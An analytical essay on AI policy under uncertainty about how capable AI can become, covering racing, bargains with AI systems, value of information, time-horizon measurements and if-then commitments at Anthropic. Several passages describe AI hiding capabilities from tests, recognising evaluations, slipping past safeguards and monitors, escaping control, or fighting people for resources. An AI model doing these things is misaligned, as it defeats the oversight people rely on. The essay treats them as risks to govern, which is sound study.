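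Being first matters only if the winner can control what it has built. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of being first, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. It values a rival's victory at half its own and a catastrophe at zero. If racing raises its chance of being first to 70%, it is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe stays below about 29%. If the country values a rival's victory at 90% of its own, the limit is about 22%. If the rival speeds up just as much, the country's chance of winning goes back to 50%, and it gains nothing in return for any added risk.

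Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is the most likely result of a full-speed attempt to have AI improve itself. They worry that leaders will accept a risk above 10% if the alternative seems to be defeat. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

If the ceiling is low, racing is less dangerous and less useful, because rivals catch up. Competition might do some good by making AI cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor add that countries have little reason to compete by neglecting safety, because accidents mostly hurt people nearby. There was no race in nuclear power like the one in nuclear weapons. But their argument leaves out military AI, which the AI Futures Project considers central to any arms race because armies depend on civilian companies for it.

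The height of the ceiling therefore doesn't determine by itself whether racing helps or harms. Racing can be mildly good under a low ceiling and disastrous under a high one. But if control turns out to be easy and the rival would use its victory terribly, racing can be wasteful under a low ceiling and worthwhile under a high one. A country that can't show it would stay in control has a weak case for racing, however high it thinks the ceiling is.

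### Bargains with AI systems

People might also try to make peace with AI systems. *AI Survival Stories* mentions a proposal by Salib and Goldstein (2024) to give AI systems legal rights. Systems that don't share human goals may fight back if people try to dominate them, and both sides may do better by cooperating as partners.

Offering an AI resources in return for peace works best when people and the AI are about equally powerful. Suppose the AI would get all of the world's resources if it fought and won, none if it lost, and 20% if it kept the peace. If it cares only about resources, it will fight when its chance of winning is above 20%. An AI with a 60% chance of winning would accept only an offer above 60%, and one almost certain to win would have no reason to accept any deal that left people much.

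Under a low ceiling, giving AI systems rights such as property and protection from being switched off could make a large population of them safer, because courts could enforce a bargain between them and people, and the systems would have something to lose. Under a high ceiling, the same rights could help an AI grow until it no longer needed the bargain. Rights also do little for safety if the systems are so weak that people can easily control them.

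An early bargain might still be useful under a high ceiling. It could prevent conflict for a few years, and a system that expected fair treatment might be more willing to admit that its goals differed from ours. People could reward such honesty without giving up the power to switch the system off. Some people may also favour giving AI systems rights, whatever the ceiling, because they think the systems could deserve them.

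### Acting without knowing the sign

When planners don't know whether a measure will help or harm, they should prefer steps they can undo. A government can restrict a model now and let its developer publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights that have been published. This favours restriction at first, if it is brief. But restrictions can also have lasting effects. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, notes that before the June order was lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases, and calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" that relies on secret standards. Expiry dates and published rules would make such powers easier to remove.

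Planners can also combine measures that do harm under different ceilings. Suppose restricting access does 10 units of good under a high ceiling and 5 units of harm under a low one. Giving many independent defenders and auditors access to the restricted models does 2 units of harm under a high ceiling, because it makes leaks more likely, but 6 units of good under a low one. Together, the two measures do 8 units of net good under a high ceiling and 1 under a low one. A compromise that halved the restriction would do 5 units of good under a high ceiling but still do 2.5 units of harm under a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise would probably fail, but a good combination can avoid that problem.

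Rodriguez and Cox describe a similar proposal on a larger scale, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The ban is meant for a high ceiling, and spreading power reduces the harm the ban could do if the ceiling is low.

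Waiting sometimes does little harm. A developer could hold back a model's weights for a few months while defenders use the model to repair their software, and most users would lose little if earlier open models were nearly as good. A state that suspects a rival's data centre can usually ask for an inspection before it considers an attack. Waiting is much riskier if the rival might finish first.

Meanwhile, governments can pursue the measures that both camps support in Asterisk, including independent audits and several of Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies. Both camps also want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. If officials can't see what the leading systems can do, they won't know when a helpful policy has become harmful.

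## What learning about the ceiling is worth and when to commit

Watching AI closely costs money, and waiting to see how capable it becomes takes time. Both are worthwhile only if planners might learn something that changes what they do.

### What a certain answer is worth

Suppose a planner could find out whether the ceiling is high or low before choosing a policy. The expected value of perfect information is how much this would improve the planner's expected result. If $p_s$ is the credence in world $s$ and $w(c,s)$ is the value of option $c$ there, it equals

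$$\sum_s p_s \max_c w(c,s) \;-\; \max_c \sum_s p_s\, w(c,s)$$

The first term is what the planner expects from choosing with full knowledge, and the second is what the best choice yields without it.

In the invented payoff table from the earlier comparison of decision rules, proceeding is worth 100 under a low ceiling and 20 under a high one, pausing is worth 60 and 70, and hedging is worth 90 and 50. At 30% credence in a high ceiling, hedging is the best immediate choice, with an expected value of 78. A planner who knew whether the ceiling was low or high would proceed if it was low and pause if it was high, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91, so knowing is worth 13 points.

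| Credence in a high ceiling | Best choice now | Value of a certain answer | Value of a test that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Proceed | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10% | Proceed | 5 | 0.6 |
| 30% | Hedge | 13 | 4.4 |
| 60% | Hedge or pause | 16 | 7.2 |
| 80% | Pause | 8 | 1.6 |
| 95% | Pause | 2 | 0 |

A certain answer is worth most at 60% credence in a high ceiling, where hedging and pausing look about equally good to the planner. At 5% it is worth only 2.5 points, because proceeding is very probably right anyway. But if all the high-ceiling payoffs were ten times larger, it would be worth 19.5 points at 5%. So people who think a high ceiling is unlikely but would matter enormously have a good reason to pay for research on it.

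### Tests that are sometimes wrong

No real test gives a certain answer. Suppose one is right 80% of the time in either world. At 30% credence, it gives a "high" result 38% of the time, which raises the credence to 63%, and the planner pauses. It gives a "low" result the other 62% of the time, which lowers the credence to about 10%, and the planner proceeds. Testing first has an expected value of 82.4, which is 4.4 points more than hedging now. Waiting for the test makes sense only if the delay reduces the expected value by less than that. If each year of waiting loses 2 points, the results have to arrive within about two years.

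At 5% credence the same test is worthless, because even a "high" result would raise the credence only to 17%, and with these payoffs the planner should proceed at any credence below 25%.

More accurate tests are worth a lot more. At 30% credence, a test that is right 70% of the time is worth 2.2 points, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 8.7. A test's value also depends on whether its errors occur mostly under a low ceiling or a high one. A very capable AI might hide what it can do, so a test could fail mainly under a high ceiling. If a test's accuracy stays at 80% under a low ceiling but falls from 80% to 40% under a high one, its value drops from 4.4 points to 0.2.

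Developers take this possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

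### Keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described the irreversibility effect, which is that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to do anything they can't undo. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't undo the damage once it floods the valley. So it can be right to wait even if the dam looks slightly better on present evidence.

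The prospect of learning how high the ceiling is can greatly affect the choice. Suppose the planner will find out in a few years. Proceeding and pausing are both permanent, but a planner who hedges now can switch to either one then and loses 3 points by doing so. With credence $p$ in a high ceiling, hedging first is worth $97-30p$, which is better than proceeding if the credence is above 6% and better than pausing if it is below about 93%. Without the prospect of learning, hedging was best only between 25% and 60%.

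This assumes that the answer arrives in time to use. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and the planner otherwise keeps hedging, the range narrows to about 14–74%.

Arrow and Fisher's problem was simpler than this one, because only development was permanent. With AI, both building superintelligence and setting up a lasting ban can permanently rule out other choices. If a superintelligence has the wrong goals and can outmatch every institution, nobody will be able to switch it off. Even if it does what its owners want, they may gain a position that nobody else can ever challenge.

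A ban would be hard to undo, even though legislators can repeal it. Researchers would have moved to other work, companies would have stopped building data centres, and the officials who enforced the ban might not want it to end. Repeal would also come too late for people who had died waiting for better medicine.

The two mistakes are still far from equally bad. An unnecessary ban might lose decades of benefits, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals could end human history. So if the ceiling is high, the irreversibility effect counts much more strongly against building superintelligence than against a ban. If the ceiling is low, only the ban removes options, because institutions can restrain even the best AI anyone can build.

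Hedging isn't perfectly reversible either. While governments wait, companies train more capable models, buy more chips and find more customers, which makes a later pause harder. The 3-point penalty for switching could easily grow each year. A planner who treats the irreversibility effect as a reason to put off every decision may lose the option to pause.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

When AI passes a supposed limit, as it did in mathematics in 2026, we learn that the limit was wrong. But if AI stops improving, that hardly proves it has reached a ceiling, because the cause might be a temporary shortage of data, money or ideas. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Anyone who had taken the slow progress of those years as a sign of a ceiling would have been badly wrong.

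Suppose a year without progress is certain if AI has reached a low ceiling and 50% likely if the ceiling is high. One such year lowers a 30% credence in a high ceiling to about 18%. If each year were independent, five stalled years would lower it to about 1%. But the causes of a stall tend to last. If a stall that has begun has a 90% chance of continuing for another year even under a high ceiling, five years lower the credence only to 12%, and ten years to 8%, which is still above the 6% at which hedging stopped being better than proceeding.

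A high ceiling is easier to confirm, but the surest way to confirm it is to build AI that approaches it. Suppose that if the ceiling is high, there is a 50% chance that in the next few years AI passes some level it could never reach under a low one. A planner who thinks a high ceiling is 30% likely could let companies keep building and pause only if AI passes that level. If pausing then is still worth 70, this plan is worth 83.5, which is 5.5 points more than hedging now. If pausing that late is worth only 33, the advantage disappears. The true value could be even lower, because by then AI might be able to resist the people trying to pause it.

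Useful signposts therefore have to come well before the dangerous level, which makes them weaker evidence. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind also warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty grows so quickly that the median forecast may not help much with decisions. They recommend tracking how much AI research is done by AI and how much obstacles slow it. They call this a fairly modest measure that could have disproportionate benefits.

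### Forecasting against people

Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. One is that AI won't be able to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This follows from their view that people are already close to the limit set by chance.

The forecasting site Metaculus has tested something close to this by comparing a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

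| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically meaningless. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

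Other results from 2026 are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. AI systems finished first and second in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

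These results are consistent with the prediction, which was only that AI wouldn't clearly win. People who expect a high ceiling should also predict a tie at the moment, since AI has to draw level before it can pull ahead. The next year or two should be much more informative, because the bots' scores should settle near zero if chance is the limit and keep rising if it isn't.

Forecasting would be a better signpost if people agreed now on what counts as a clear win. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction needs some care to state precisely, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Officials could set a threshold, such as a lead of 5 points per question in two consecutive seasons.

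Even a clear win for AI would show only that people weren't at the limit of forecasting, not how much further AI could go. A lasting tie wouldn't show that AI is near its limit at hacking or designing viruses. The pair make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which matters more for safety but is harder to test. In one experiment they discuss, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus.

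### Time horizons

The most closely watched measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

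Progress has since sped up. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and at that pace would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, in a little under two years. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from February 2026, had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

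The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a trigger set at a particular horizon could therefore go off about four months early or late.

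Tests also become less precise as models improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too low by March, when a new model reached about 12 hours. But models could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the new model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour figure from November comes from a different set of tasks, so it can't be fairly compared with the January forecast, even though the two numbers are close.

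A sceptic could also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon is 33 times longer than the one from OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If real-world horizons were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would be only about a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the gap is widening.

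METR has begun to test skills that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that ceilings differ between domains, although such weaknesses have often been temporary.

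Time horizons are good evidence against a ceiling just above today's systems, especially in software. They are much less informative about how high AI can eventually go, because they compare AI with people and cannot score a task that no person could ever finish.

### Returns to extra computing power

Planners could instead watch how much AI improves with each tenfold increase in computing power. They would learn most from mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. If AI stopped improving at diplomacy, it might be because nobody knew how to score it. That explanation wouldn't apply to mathematics, so falling returns there would be better evidence of a ceiling.

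Suppose three tenfold increases in computing power let AI solve 40, then 20, then 10 more problems from a fixed list. If that pattern continued, all further increases would add no more than 10 problems in total. If each increase had added 40 instead, there would be no sign of a ceiling yet. The halving could also mean that only very hard problems were left on the list, so researchers would have to repeat the test with new problems. A better algorithm could also restart progress. Genewein and colleagues note that the usual formulas for how performance improves with computing power predict well over a limited range but sometimes fail.

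So far, the evidence points to continued returns on tasks whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of models trained to reason step by step. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A planner shouldn't assume that returns in mathematics carry over to running a company or winning a war. But a system far ahead of people in coding alone could do a lot of damage.

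AI companies hold the best data on returns, and outsiders see little of it. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic that found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion about them.

### How if-then commitments work

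In an if-then commitment, a company or government names a dangerous capability (the "if") and what it will do when an AI system has it (the "then"), such as strengthen security, tell regulators or stop training. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this settles who will act and how, without anyone having to predict when that will be necessary. Dutch flood planners and American defence planners already work in a similar way, monitoring conditions and adapting their plans.

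Specifying what evidence would justify a pause avoids a common problem with government planning, which usually starts from estimates of likelihood. The UK's national assessment of security risks, for instance, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. A planner with no defensible probability for a high ceiling can't show that the risk is likely enough to include, but can still specify that evidence.

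It may also be easier to agree on a rule before anyone knows whom it will hurt. A company has little reason to fight a threshold it doesn't expect to reach soon. Once it is a month from reaching the threshold and customers are waiting, it has a strong incentive to argue about what the threshold means.

The trigger has to go off early enough for people to respond. If the response takes $L$ months and capability doubles every $d$ months, the trigger should be no higher than

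$$2^{-L/d}$$

of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a response that takes six months needs a trigger at about a third of the dangerous level, and one that takes a year needs a trigger at about a tenth. Allowing for measurements that are too low by a factor of 2.3 brings the tenth down to about 4%. If AI then speeds up its own development and the doubling time halves, a year's notice requires a trigger at about 1%, before any allowance for error.

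A trigger that low will look like a false alarm when it goes off, because the systems will still seem fairly harmless. Sometimes it will be one. With the 80% test at 30% credence, 37% of "high" results come from a low-ceiling world. People who agree to a trigger need to accept this beforehand, or they will be tempted to ignore the trigger when it goes off. A staged response would help, starting with more testing and tighter security and moving to a pause only if the evidence keeps getting worse.

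Voluntary commitments have other weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds vary widely between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one. Without enforcement, commercial pressure usually prevails. They want governments to standardize the thresholds, verify them and enforce them.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold that bears on the ceiling. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI's own research is the cause. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

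METR investigated the question with unusually good access to the company. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Cotra, who didn't work on the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had crossed it, but agrees that their catastrophic risk was low.

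The threshold of 2 is near the middle of METR's range, so a reasonable person could argue either way, and a company could keep going in good faith. Outsiders can't settle the argument themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but a government relying on this trigger would need the unredacted evidence.

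Simpler tests are unlikely to resolve it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models had exhausted Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. The company also revises its own thresholds, and it revised this one before the August report. Revising a threshold is sensible when a test stops working, but a promise is worth less if the company that made it can redefine the condition.

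If research doubles in speed, planners have less time to find out how high the ceiling is. Evidence they expected to gather over the next four years might arrive in two, so they have to begin sooner on any response that takes a fixed time to prepare. The faster pace doesn't reveal the ceiling's height, since AI can also climb quickly towards a low one.

### Promises to stop alone

The "then" has also weakened. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cite this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

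There is a reasonable case for the decision, since a developer that stops alone gives less careful rivals an advantage, and a promise that everyone expects it to break under pressure does little good. But a threshold with no definite consequence may prompt a discussion without committing anyone to act on the result.

A developer could instead promise to pause if its main rivals do the same and inspectors can verify it. The developer would lose less ground to competitors, and governments would have something specific to negotiate, but the promise offers no protection if the rivals refuse.

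Companies sometimes slow down without such a rule. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after their systems misbehaved in a series of incidents. These slowdowns show that developers can respond to evidence. But each company decided for itself when to slow down and when it had done enough, and a company in a closer race might decide differently.

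### When low risk means limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In October, METR's reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

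The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which makes the criticism more credible. Some examples that the company withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

How reassuring this is depends on the ceiling. If AI is about to level off, future models will also be too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the ceiling is high, the verdict applies only to the models that METR considered. The review covered models as of July but appeared on 20 October. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best systems could handle tasks almost twice as long by then.

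A verdict based on good safeguards would last longer, but a capable enough AI could get past them. So developers who expect a high ceiling should work to replace the argument that their AI couldn't cause serious harm with the argument that it wouldn't, or that they would stop it, before the first argument fails. Reviewers could help by stating, with each verdict, the capability level at which they would withdraw it. A regulator could then require a new review before any developer trains a system expected to reach that level.
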